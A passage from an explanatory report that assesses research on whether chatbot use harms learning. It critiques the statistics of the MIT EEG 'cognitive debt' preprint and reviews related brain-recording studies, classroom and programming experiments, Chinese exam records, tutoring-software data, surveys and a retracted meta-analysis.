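Bayes' theorem applies here too, with a significant result in place of a brain signal. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, of which 20 are right, so $R$ is 20 to 80, or 0.25. At 20 percent power, they detect four of the 20 true effects. They also get about four false positives from the 80 wrong ideas, so half of their significant findings are true. At 80 percent power, they detect 16 true effects with the same four false positives, so 80 percent of their significant findings are true.

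Button's team estimated the power of 730 neuroscience studies, using pooled results from meta-analyses as the best guess at the true effects. Median power was 21 percent overall and 8 percent in neuroimaging. These figures are often cited against brain research, but Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017), in *Power-up*, argued that a single median obscures large differences between studies. They reanalysed the same 730 studies and found several clusters with very different power. Power was extremely low where the meta-analysis had found no effect, and particularly low in studies linking single genes to traits. The median is therefore a poor guide to the power of any particular EEG study.

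The formula also assumes that researchers run one test and report it whatever the result. *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power* lists bias, such as selective reporting, as a third influence on how trustworthy statistically significant findings are, along with power and the odds before the study that the effect is real.

For the MIT study, the answer depends a lot on which claim one puts into the formula. People who compose sentences and people who paste them are unlikely to have identical brain signals, so the odds that *some* difference existed were high before the study. The odds were much lower for any particular claim, such as a weaker link from one named electrode to another in the theta band.

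### A thousand tests at once

The MIT team compared connectivity at up to 1,024 pairs of electrodes. A test at the 0.05 level gives a false positive 5 percent of the time when there is no real difference, so 1,024 tests would produce about 51 "significant" pairs even if the tool had no effect on the brain. Repeating those tests across four frequency bands and three comparisons between groups would bring the total to 12,288 tests and about 614 false positives.

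The table shows how many pairs differed significantly between two groups, in either direction, summed from the counts in the paper's appendix. Without correction, chance alone would produce about 51 such pairs in each cell.

| Comparison | Delta | Theta | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool and ChatGPT | 109 | 94 | 121 | 107 |
| ChatGPT and search engine | 47 | 45 | 48 | 23 |

If the team did not correct for the number of tests, the ChatGPT and search groups differed at no more electrode pairs than one would expect from chance, which is about 51. The unaided writers and the ChatGPT group differed at about twice as many, but even that is weaker evidence than it looks. Neighbouring electrodes pick up much of the same activity, and one unusual electrode can affect dozens of pairs, so false positives come in clumps. The average number of false positives would still be about 51, but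 a single experiment could easily produce far more or far fewer.

If the team did correct, the same counts are much stronger evidence. The usual method is false-discovery-rate correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those a researcher keeps. In the common version, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit. With 1,024 p-values, the limit for the smallest is 0.05 divided by 1,024, the limit for the second smallest is twice that, and so on. The researcher finds the last p-value in the list that is under its limit, then keeps it and everything before it. If 121 alpha pairs survived this procedure, the weakest had a p-value of at most 0.0059, and at most about six of the 121 would be expected to be false.

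Kosmyna and colleagues write that they applied false-discovery-rate correction "when multiple comparisons were involved", but they do not say which rate they used or whether they treated all 1,024 pairs as one set of tests. The full list of p-values would settle part of this, because if any of the 121 alpha pairs has a p-value between 0.006 and 0.05, the team cannot have corrected across all pairs at the 5 percent rate.

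### The critique by Stanković and colleagues

The most detailed published criticism of the statistics comes from Stanković and colleagues, four researchers in Vienna and Dresden. They congratulate the MIT team on starting important research and collecting a valuable dataset, and offer their comments to help prepare the paper for peer review. Their main objection is that the sample is too small for the number of comparisons.

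The critics calculated that the design needed about 159 participants, assuming three groups, four measurements per person, a correlation of 0.5 between one person's measurements, a medium effect and 95 percent power. Other reasonable assumptions give quite different numbers. The same calculation gives about 100 people with 80 percent power, a more common target, and roughly 65 with a large effect and 95 percent power. On the critics' own assumptions, a study of 54 has about an even chance of detecting a medium difference between groups. Those odds are poor, though not hopeless, and they apply to a single test before any correction for a thousand others. Session 4 had a third as many people. Some of the comparisons between essay topics rest on two to four essays per group, which the critics consider too few to find any stable pattern.

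Their second complaint is that nobody can check the analysis from what the paper reports. The team apparently ran a separate analysis of variance (a test for differences among several groups or sessions) for each pair of electrodes, and capped the number at 1,000 without clearly saying how it chose them. The paper does not report the results of those tests and often omits F-statistics, which readers could use to recompute p-values. It labels connections "significant" or "highly significant" instead of giving effect sizes, which would show how large the differences were.

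The critics also point out that the paper's "significant connections" are differences between groups, so a group with fewer of them did not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. They add that the ChatGPT group had more of these connections than the search group in some frequency bands.

Other problems are plain inconsistencies:

- One figure reports a measure for people who moved from no tool to the search engine, a group that does not exist in the design.
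- The paper says that 55 people completed all the experiments and analyses 54, without explaining why it dropped one.
- The results and the discussion disagree about which group could quote its essays in session 4.
- The interviewers asked people about the arguments in their essays, a better sign of engagement than reciting a sentence, but the paper does not report the answers.

A 206-page preprint will contain some slips like these, and they do not show that the main finding is wrong. But they make it unsafe to rely on any one sentence of the paper without checking the tables.

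The critics also overreach in places. They treat the lack of a significant difference in quoting between search users and unaided writers as a null effect that counts against cognitive debt. The raw numbers were nearly identical, which does support them, but failing to find a difference between two groups of 18 is weak evidence that none exists, for the reasons they give elsewhere. They also suggest that the results reflect where people directed their attention, but the study's design cannot confirm that explanation or the MIT team's.

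Kosmyna and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They could answer most of the statistical objections without recruiting more participants, by releasing all their p-values and stating how they corrected them.

### Peer review

The preprint does not appear to have passed peer review by December 2026, eighteen months after its release. In their FAQ, Kosmyna and Hauptmann wrote that the review had just begun and could take from four months to two years. They said they had released the paper early to collect feedback on an urgent topic. The Media Lab's page still cited it as a preprint in August 2026, as did *PAUSE*, a paper from September 2026.

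Peer reviewers would probably have asked for the missing test statistics and might have asked for a more modest abstract, but the sample of 54 would still have been small.

### The closest tests with essays

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the MIT study, meaning one that repeats the original task, groups and analysis with new people. Researchers have recorded brain activity during AI use in several other ways, but most of those studies were designed to answer a different question.

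The closest example is a trial at Heidelberg University. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to randomly assign 160 students to write an analytical essay of 350 to 600 words with either GPT-4 or a plain text editor. The trial uses functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), the light-based method that Soltanlou's team used with children, and a camera that measures pupil size. With 80 people per group, it would have about an 88 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between the groups.

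The Heidelberg design also avoids a weakness of the MIT one. Writers have no time limit, only a suggestion to spend 30 minutes, so the task resembles homework. They know that instructors will grade and rank their essays, which gives them a reason to care. The publication is a protocol, so it contains no results, and even good results would cover only a single session. The trial has no search engine group and no EEG, so if its ChatGPT users show less prefrontal activity, that will support the MIT team's general idea but won't confirm any of its connectivity findings.

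*Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025) also used fNIRS, with people who worked alongside a language model on tasks that varied in how subjective they were. It treats activity in the prefrontal cortex as a measure of mental workload because the area is involved in problem-solving, planning and memory. Specialists in the method warn against inferring effort from activity in a brain region in this way.

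*The extended hollowed mind*, a December 2025 review, mentions EEG research in which using a language model lowered theta power at the front of the head. It says the drop could mean greater efficiency or less of the effort needed for learning. The review calls the evidence preliminary and asks for replications.

### Brain recordings of people who code with AI

Kosmyna and Hauptmann announced in 2025 that their next study would be about "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and let an AI write the code. They had already collected the data and were analyzing it and writing a draft. No paper seems to have appeared yet. Two other teams have since published EEG studies of programmers.

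*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) is the stronger of the two studies. The researchers recruited 60 computer science students, 34 in Bari and 26 in Copenhagen. Each student did two 20-minute Java tasks, one with ChatGPT and one without, and the order of tasks and conditions varied. The main EEG measure was the ratio of theta power at the front of the head to alpha power further back, which tends to rise when a task is more demanding. The researchers registered their design and hypotheses in advance and listed later changes in an appendix. They also report that they corrected for multiple tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, at the 5 percent level within each type of signal.

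The ratio was lower with ChatGPT, but only in the first task. In the second task, people who used ChatGPT blinked more. The researchers interpreted both results as signs of reduced engagement, since people tend to blink less when reading intently. The effects did not differ between undergraduates and graduate students. Skin conductance and heart rate variability, recorded only in Bari, did not differ between the two conditions.

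This result partly agrees with the MIT study and is probably the best evidence so far that AI help lowers an EEG sign of effort. It is not a replication, because the task, the signal and the analysis all differ. The finding is also weaker than one would expect from a sample of 60 students, because each student did each task under only one condition. A comparison within the first task is therefore between two groups of about 30, which loses the main advantage of testing each person twice. If ChatGPT reliably lowered the ratio, one would expect a difference in the second task too, unless tiredness or habit hid it. The study did not test what the students could do afterwards without ChatGPT.

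The second study, *The Vibe Paradox* (Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026), recorded 11 students at Oregon State University. Each student had one 20-minute session with a chat assistant that proposes changes for the programmer to apply, and one with an agent that edits the files itself. One session was on the student's own project and the other on unfamiliar code. Nobody worked without AI, so the study cannot compare AI use with unaided programming.

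The team used nearly the same theta-to-alpha ratio, measured against each person's resting level, and found it was higher with the agent. On the students' own projects, the typical ratio was about 2.6 times the resting level with the agent and twice the resting level with the chat assistant. On the unfamiliar code, it was 1.6 times with the agent and 1.3 times with the chat assistant. If brain activity falls as the tool does more of the work, as the MIT team proposed, the ratio should have been lower with the agent, which did more. The researchers suggest that supervising an agent is hard work because people have to specify larger changes and then check whether the program works.

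Only five students used the agent on their own project, and the headset failed to record a usable signal for two of them. The highest load in the study therefore comes from three people, and the lower figure it is compared with comes from six different people. Schutz and colleagues analysed 7,924 two-second stretches of EEG, but many recordings of one person provide little information about how people differ. They acknowledge most of this, describe the EEG results without testing them for significance, and call the study exploratory.

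The discussion in Schutz and colleagues' study of students coding with an AI agent has the heading "Two Myths of Vibe Coding, Busted!" One of the myths is that programmers stay invested in their own projects when an agent writes the code. The evidence against it is a comparison of alpha power at two electrodes on the left and right of the forehead, which some researchers use as an index of whether a person is drawn towards an activity or away from it. The index stayed near zero when students used the agent. Schutz and colleagues infer that the students had become indifferent to the outcome, and call this "interest atrophy". But the index would also be near zero if it did not pick up motivation in this setting. The team placed electrodes next to the usual sites, not on them, and used a dry headset, which gives a noisier signal than laboratory equipment.

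It therefore does little to contradict the MIT study. It is useful mainly as a warning that AI tools differ, so a result from people who paste ChatGPT's paragraphs into an essay may not hold for people who direct an agent and check its work.

### Studies that ask something else

*Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) is a rare brain study of AI use in young children, the group that matters most in the school debate. The researchers used fNIRS to record brain activity while children told stories with a chatbot, with a parent, and with both. The study examined how far children treat a chatbot as a being with thoughts and feelings, so the recordings concern social perception and don't show whether chatbots weaken learning.

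*Mapping generative AI use in the human brain* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compared practical uses of AI with social and emotional ones and linked them to different neural, academic and mental health profiles. These links cannot show that using a chatbot changed anyone's brain, because people choose how they use AI, and someone who is already lonely or struggling may turn to a chatbot for company.

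The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge (2026) includes two more brain studies in its survey of over 30. One was an fNIRS experiment with 87 people on feedback from chatbots. The other tested NeuroChat, a tutor that adjusts its answers to the learner's EEG, with 24 people. Both are relevant to chatbot design.

Counting papers by their titles can mislead. The full title of *The cognitive impacts of large language model interactions* (2025), by Jiang, Wu and Leung, ends with "using EEG analysis", but the abstract reports tests of a new AI model on four existing EEG datasets built for recognising emotions. The main result is the model's classification accuracy. Anyone who cites the paper as a second experiment on how chatbots affect the brain has probably read only the title.

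### What a direct replication would take

A replication should plan for effects smaller than the published ones, which are likely to be inflated. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium difference between any two groups, it would need 64 people in each of the three groups, or 192 people. Four sessions each would produce 768 headset recordings, compared with about 180 in the MIT study. The cost is presumably one reason why nobody has done such a replication.

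Choosing the main outcome in advance would have more benefits than drawbacks. For example, a team could average each person's theta connectivity over all pairs of electrodes and compare those averages between groups. This would require one test per comparison instead of a thousand. The team would then have less need to correct for multiple testing, and could report an effect size that other people can check. Individual pairs could go into an analysis clearly labelled exploratory.

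The replication would also need the extra groups missing from session 4, including people who write unaided all four times. Kosmyna and colleagues want future work to address the limitations they list, such as the narrow sample and the single chatbot. Some of these changes would improve the study but make it a less exact replication. If it then found no difference, the new model or the new participants could be the reason. A team with enough money might keep the original task for the main groups and test the variations in separate groups.

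An easier check needs no new participants. Someone with the MIT recordings could randomly shuffle which group each person's data belongs to and count the significant pairs again. Repeating this a few thousand times would show how often chance alone produces at least 121 alpha differences in this dataset, where electrodes pick up overlapping signals. If that happens in one shuffle out of 1,000, the groups' signals almost certainly differed, but if it happens in one out of five, the main EEG finding is very weak evidence of a difference.

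## Experiments and surveys that measure learning and thinking directly

Shuffling the MIT recordings could show whether the groups' brain signals really differed, but not whether the ChatGPT users learned less. Researchers can test learning without recording brain activity by letting some people use AI for a task, then taking it away and giving everyone the same test. Of the several teams that have done this since 2023, some found that AI users learned less and others found that they learned more. Much of the difference seems to come from whether people used the AI to get answers or explanations.

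### A chatbot that gave answers and one that withheld them

Probably the best-known of these experiments took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes four 90-minute mathematics sessions with nearly a thousand pupils in grades 9 to 11. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils solved practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam without any help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the pupils' grades.

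The groups differed only in how they practised. Some classes worked with their books and notes. Others had laptops with "GPT Base", a ChatGPT-like chat window running on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third set of classes used "GPT Tutor", which ran on the same model with longer instructions. These contained the correct solution to each problem and pupils' usual mistakes, and told the model to give hints without revealing the answer. The school assigns pupils to ordinary classes at random, and the researchers divided the classes among the three groups, so the groups should have been similar at the start.

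The table gives scores out of 100. Each chatbot group's score is the average of the group without AI plus the chatbot's estimated effect, based on figures from the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (1% lower) |

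The estimated loss for GPT Base is fairly uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 point to about 10. For GPT Tutor, the interval runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 2, so the tutor probably neither harmed nor helped pupils much. Pupils who had more than doubled their practice scores with it did no better in the exam than pupils who had used only books.

Bastani and colleagues concluded that GPT Base lowered exam scores mainly because pupils used it as a crutch. Pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?" The researchers also considered whether GPT Base had taught pupils wrong methods, since it gave the right answer only 51 percent of the time. If so, pupils should have lost the most on exam problems whose practice versions it usually got wrong. Its logic errors lowered practice scores but had no reliable effect on exam scores, and its arithmetic errors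 had only a weak effect on the exam.

This evidence is indirect because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways. It had the correct solutions, and it withheld them. Testing a third chatbot that had the correct solutions and gave them to pupils would have separated the effects of these two differences. That chatbot would also be closer to what pupils use now, since current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did in 2023.

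Pupils who used GPT Base did not realise they had learned less. Those who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better in the exam.

The exam took place in the same session as the practice, so it measured how much pupils learned from one practice period, not whether their mathematical ability declined over the semester. A pupil who learned little about combinatorics that day could still learn it the following week.

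### Programmers learning an unfamiliar tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment with 52 programmers, mostly freelancers and professional developers. The research was done at Anthropic, which sells AI for writing code, so the company had no obvious interest in getting this result. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half could ask a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

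According to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*, the group with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without one averaged 67 percent. The standardised difference was 0.74, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The group with the assistant was not reliably faster, although all 26 of its members finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not.

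Anthropic summarised the result as scores that were 17 percent lower. The gap was actually 17 percentage points, so the AI group scored about a quarter lower in relative terms. The 17 percent in the Turkish experiment is a relative figure, equal to a gap of 5.4 points out of 100. Readers who see both numbers could easily mistake them for the same effect.

Shen and Tamkin's pilot study of 20 people produced a standardised difference of 1.7. They assumed that such a small pilot had exaggerated the effect and halved it when planning the main study, which found an effect smaller than even the halved estimate. In their early pilots on one recruitment platform, 35 percent of people in the group without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after an explicit warning. This is a problem for any online experiment on AI. The researchers moved to another platform and checked screen recordings.

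They also used the recordings to sort the AI group by how people worked with the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had the assistant debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
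| Had code generated, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33 percent. The 12 in the last three averaged about 69 percent, nearly the same as the programmers who had no AI. Because participants chose how to use the assistant, we can't tell from these averages whether asking conceptual questions protects learning. Someone who likes to understand things may both ask such questions and do well on quizzes. An experiment could test whether the questions help by assigning people to use the assistant in different ways.

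Later studies of programmers are small and do not all agree. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and developers write one piece of code themselves and produce another with a chat assistant. They then planted errors in both and asked the participants to find them. Participants found 11 percent more of the errors in code they had written themselves, and took 20 percent less time. According to the same paper, an earlier experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues with 21 people found no major difference in understanding. Oertel's team calls the gap "cognitive debt", meaning that someone understands a particular program too poorly to work on it. The MIT team uses the term for a long-term loss of ability, which none of these experiments measured.

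### Experiments that found gains, and tests weeks later

The essay-writing experiment most like the MIT one, apart from the EEG, found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an analytical essay in a supervised room, with or without access to ordinary AI tools. Everyone then took tests without AI, immediately and a week later. The students with access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the immediate test, and the gain was still there after a week. If scores follow a bell curve, about 61 percent of them did better than the average student without access. Access hardly changed the quality of the essays.

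Of the Middlebury College students allowed to use AI, 69 percent did. About 44 percent had it explain difficult concepts, and only 16 percent had it draft text. In the MIT study, the ChatGPT group's most common request was to write the essay. The two experiments are compatible if a chatbot helps people who use it to understand a text and harms people who use it to avoid writing one. Unlike the MIT participants, the Middlebury students also had a topic to learn.

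Chatbots that researchers designed for teaching have done well too. According to Strömberg and colleagues, Kestin and colleagues found that first-year students in a Harvard physics course learned more in less time with a specialised AI tutor than in a class built around active learning. *PAUSE* cites an experiment by Makransky and colleagues in which a chatbot that made students explain their reasoning led to better assessment results than traditional instruction. In a 2024 experiment with 274 people, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, those who got mathematics hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, against 1.85 percent for people without hints. The difference between ChatGPT's hints and those of human tutors was not statistically significant, but that does not establish the equivalence claimed in the title.

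Most of these experiments tested people within a week. The longest follow-up was in a Brazilian trial by Barcaui, in which business undergraduates studied a unit on AI with or without unrestricted use of ChatGPT. Six weeks later, the ChatGPT group remembered about 11 percentage points less, a standardised difference of 0.68. The blog post *The word permanent isn't in the paper* (2026) calls the trial clean and the effect meaningful, but objects to a tweet that combined it with another study to claim that the harm "doesn't reverse". Barcaui's result is good evidence that students who learned less were still behind six weeks later, but the trial measured only what they remembered of one course and didn't test whether they had become worse at learning new material.

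Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that ability. In three experiments with 1,222 people, AI improved participants' performance in mathematics and reading while they had it, but afterwards they did worse on unaided tasks and gave up sooner. A drop in persistence could matter more to a school than a gap in one topic, because it might carry over to other subjects. But the drop could also be a short-lived reaction to losing a convenient tool.

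Older research suggests that offloading harms memory less when people expect a test. In three experiments with 172 people each, Grinschgl and colleagues found that offloading improved performance on the task but worsened performance on a surprise memory test. When people knew about the test and had to offload, the harm almost disappeared. This fits the MIT study, in which ChatGPT users got much better at quoting from their essays once they knew the question was coming. Schools nearly always announce their exams, so experiments with surprise tests may overstate what pupils would lose.

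### Exam results of 26,811 Chinese students

In experiments, researchers choose the tool and the task. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) instead studies what happens when teenagers use AI as they like. It analyses 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked the students whether they used generative AI and when they had started. About 80 percent said they did, mostly Chinese tools such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

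A simple comparison of users and non-users would be misleading, because the two groups may differ in other ways. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (N_{\text{after}} - N_{\text{before}})$$

The researchers compared the change in average results among students who took up AI with the change over the same months among students who never did. Time spent on a homework assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes among AI users and stayed at 64 minutes among the others, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 19 minutes. Subtracting each group's earlier average removes fixed differences between the groups, such as ability, and subtracting the change among non-users removes anything that affected everyone, such as a harder exam. Students started in different months, so the researchers made this calculation for each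 starting month and averaged the results.

Six to ten months after starting, AI users' homework scores were 18 percent higher and their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20 percent lower. The exam losses were larger in social science subjects (27 percent) than in English (17 percent) or Chinese (9 percent), and larger in lower secondary school (24 percent) than in upper secondary (17 percent). Students whose marks were in the top third before they used AI lost more than those in the bottom third.

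The method assumes that, without AI, the users' results would have moved in parallel with the non-users'. The two groups' exam scores moved together before the users started, and were only about 0.2 percent apart. The method cannot remove the effect of something else that happened to students just as they started using AI, such as losing interest in school. Strömberg and colleagues reply that losing 20 percent over six months is extremely rare among students not using AI, and that only five ever did.

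The starting dates are a weaker point, because students reported them from memory, up to two and a half years later. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered with each tool, but nobody could check whether they did. The researchers argue that if students had reported dates that were too late, their scores would have started falling before those dates, and the data show no such fall. But a student might also have dated the start of AI use by when their marks slipped, which would create a sharp turn at the reported date even if AI was only part of the reason.

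The size of the effect is another reason for caution. A fall of 20 percent is 1.4 standard deviations here, almost three times a medium effect by the usual convention. Part of the reason is that averages over seven to nine subjects vary less between students than marks in one subject do, and a smaller spread makes the standardised effect bigger. In mathematics alone the loss was 0.84 standard deviations. The 17 percent loss in Turkey was only about 0.2 standard deviations, so by that measure the Chinese loss in mathematics was about four times as large, although Strömberg and colleagues find it reassuring that their 20 percent is close to the Turkish figure.

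It is not obvious how homework could account for all of it, since AI users saved only 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, about 5 to 6 percent of their total study time. The researchers suggest that these pupils probably also outsourced smaller weekday tasks, that practice teaches more than other kinds of study, and that pupils who skip practice then get less out of lessons. These explanations are plausible, but the records do not show what pupils did with their other schoolwork.

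Other results do point to students having AI do their homework. Users who reported less than an hour of AI a week lost 5 percent, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30 percent. After more than five months of use, 81 percent of users finished their homework in under 50 minutes, faster than almost any non-user. The users who still took 50 to 65 minutes got about the same exam scores as non-users who took that long. Their exam scores before AI had been average, so they were not simply the best students. Strömberg and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect, since motivation or strict parents could explain both the extra time on homework and the better marks.

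#### How the results get larger in summaries

The abstract gives losses of 18 percent on the college entrance exam and 24 percent on the high school entrance exam. These estimates are for students who had used AI for two years or more, so they had started by mid-2023, when few students in the county used it. The average loss among all AI users was about 7 percent. The researchers also could not check the trend before AI as well as they did for the monthly exams, because they have only one or two entrance-exam results per student.

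In *The 50 Percent Problem*, the education writer Benjamin Riley reported that "overall student performance" had fallen by 24 percent on monthly exams and 18 percent on entrance exams. But the researchers calculated that AI had lowered the county's average monthly exam score by 9.9 percent by June 2025. The essay's title refers to its claim that about half of all students had fully outsourced their homework. The paper's figure is half of the students who had used AI for more than five months, which is at most 40 percent of all students. The OECD's *Generative AI Use by Students Causes Significant Decline in Academic Performance* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its register of AI incidents, lists the study as a case in which AI use "directly leads" to a decline.

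The evidence for a loss is stronger than the estimate of its size. The finding agrees with the Turkish experiment, and the loss grows with use. But the estimated loss after five months fell from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent in June 2025, so even a correct average for the whole period might overstate what new users lose now.

### Word problems, graph problems and supervised tests

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) is the analysis of tutoring software that PAUSE describes. It uses records from ALEKS, a mathematics program owned by the publisher McGraw Hill. The records do not show who used a chatbot, so the team compared two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into ChatGPT within seconds, but this was much harder with problems that require moving points or lines on an interactive graph. If students were using chatbots,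 the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

The relative time did fall over the next eleven quarters, by 31 percent in high school, 27 percent in college and 9 percent in middle school, with no detectable change in grade 5. The team then looked at 12.2 million response times from ALEKS placement tests, which colleges use to assign new students to mathematics courses. Relative to graph problems, students' times on word problems fell by about 12 percent on unsupervised tests but did not change on supervised ones. If students had become quicker at word problems, they should have been quicker under supervision too.

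This is strong evidence that students used chatbots. The evidence that they learned less is weaker, because it comes from answers to 6,698 randomly chosen questions on supervised tests, not from the 3.2 million interactions in the headlines. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. A student who would have had a 50 percent chance of answering correctly would now have about a 43 percent chance. The confidence interval for that chance runs from 36 percent to just under 50 percent, so the effect could be large or close to zero.

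On unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85 percent. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that no change in courses, software or student intake could lower scores under supervision and raise them without it. But the two changes could have separate causes. Students who look up answers on unsupervised tests would raise those scores whatever they had learned. Something else, such as a decline in reading after the pandemic, could lower supervised scores on word problems more than on graph problems. The reversal shows that students use AI when nobody is watching, but it does not establish why supervised scores fell.

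The students whose study time fell were not the ones who took the placement tests, so nobody can link a quick chatbot session to a later wrong answer. The team lists this among its limitations. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, and the fifth was an intern there. FutureEd, an education think tank, points out that the paper had not been peer reviewed and does not settle how much AI harms learning.

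### Surveys of effort and critical thinking

Two surveys from 2025 often appear next to the MIT study in discussions of AI and thinking. Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people who mostly handle information in their jobs. According to *PAUSE*, those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. They also described shifting from solving problems to checking and combining what the AI produced. Gerlich studied 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, especially if they were young.

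Lee's survey measured how much effort people remembered putting into a task. Workers may put less thought into an email because it needs no more, and may still think as well as ever about things that matter to them. People also judge their own mental work poorly, as the Turkish pupils did. In an earlier study of 70 undergraduates by Rismanchian and colleagues, more than half of the students whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it.

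Gerlich's correlation could arise even if AI had no effect on anyone's thinking. Suppose 60 percent of weak critical thinkers use AI every day because they find it helpful, and only 30 percent of strong ones do. In a survey of 100 weak and 100 strong thinkers, 60 of the 90 daily users would be weak (67 percent), compared with 40 of the 110 others (36 percent). A researcher would find a clear negative relation between AI use and critical thinking.

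Gerlich also attributed the relation to cognitive offloading, because people who used AI more offloaded more, and people who offloaded more scored lower. This kind of analysis estimates how much of a correlation runs through a third variable, but it assumes the order of causes. People who think less critically might offload more and therefore use AI more, and a single survey cannot tell the two orders apart.

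To show a decline, a researcher has to measure the same people at least twice, and neither survey did. Both are useful for deciding what to test, and Lee's reasonably describes how people experience working with AI. Shen and Tamkin, whose own result supports the worry, cite both and warn that such surveys may not capture what AI use causes.

### A retracted meta-analysis of learning gains

People who favour AI in schools have also overread weak evidence. Wang and Fan's 2025 meta-analysis of 51 studies reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance by an average of 0.87 standard deviations, which would be an enormous gain for any teaching method. Other papers had cited it hundreds of times, according to Mind Matters, which was relaying a report by Ars Technica. Ben Williamson, who studies digital education at the University of Edinburgh, told Ars Technica that many people on social media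 had treated it as some of the first "gold standard" evidence of benefits.

Springer Nature, the publisher, retracted the paper in 2026. According to Futurism's *Lesson Unlearned*, the retraction note cited discrepancies that undermined the editor's confidence in the analysis and its conclusions. The retraction removes what had looked like the best evidence that ChatGPT helps students a lot, but it does not show that ChatGPT fails to help them.

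Even a meta-analysis without errors would be limited by the studies available. Riley reports that, in a Stanford review of more than 800 studies of AI in education, only about 20 used designs that could establish cause. The result also depends on which score a study reports. The Turkish pupils with GPT Tutor gained about 1.3 standard deviations in practice but nothing on the exam, where those with GPT Base lost 0.2. A meta-analysis that pools scores students earned while they had the chatbot will find large gains, because those scores partly reflect the chatbot's work.

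The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026) reports no significant differences by discipline, duration, platform or model version. It suggests that the effects are similar across these groups, which is risky to infer from non-significant results. For schools, the most important distinction is whether students are tested with or without the tool, because the Turkish experiment found a gain on tests taken with it but a loss on tests taken without it.

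### Which harms have good support

The best-supported harm is fairly narrow. People learn less when they let AI do work that was meant to teach them something. Randomised experiments support this for high school mathematics and for adults learning a programming tool, and the Chinese exam results suggest that the loss adds up over months of homework. There is some evidence that the loss lasts for weeks, mainly from Barcaui's experiment and the two large sets of records.

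The evidence does not support the broader claim that AI harms learning however people use it. The Middlebury students gained from ordinary chatbots, and pupils with GPT Tutor did about as well as pupils without it. No one has tested whether AI causes a general decline in the ability to think, although Liu's finding on persistence is a reason to look for one.

For school policy, the largest gap in the evidence is the shortage of data on young children. The Turkish pupils were in grades 9 to 11, the Chinese students were in grades 7 to 12, and the other experiments with ages or occupations given here mostly involved adults. The youngest pupils in the tutoring records were in grade 5, and they did not change how long they spent on word problems. This is little evidence for a rule about seven-year-olds. A legislator could still argue that young children have more to lose, or that schools should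 wait for evidence, but neither argument is a research finding.

These studies bear on school rules more directly than EEG does because they measure the learning and thinking that schools are trying to produce. With exam results, researchers don't have to decide whether a weaker theta rhythm means efficiency or disengagement. Experiments can also compare the options a school has. The Turkish experiment compared two kinds of chatbot that a school can buy, one that gives answers and one that gives hints. No brain-recording study so far has compared two such products and then tested what pupils learned.

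These studies also show where a rule would have to apply. The Chinese students fell behind while using apps they had chosen themselves for weekend homework, so a ban on AI products in classrooms would not have covered that use. Their teachers had little chance of noticing from the homework alone, because among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with the highest marks tended to do worst in the exam.

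## How journalists and researchers restated the MIT study

The Turkish experiment and the Chinese exam records measured what pupils had learned. The MIT team did not test learning or critical thinking, but within two weeks of the preprint's release, several news outlets had presented it as evidence that ChatGPT harms one or both.

### "GPT kindergarten"

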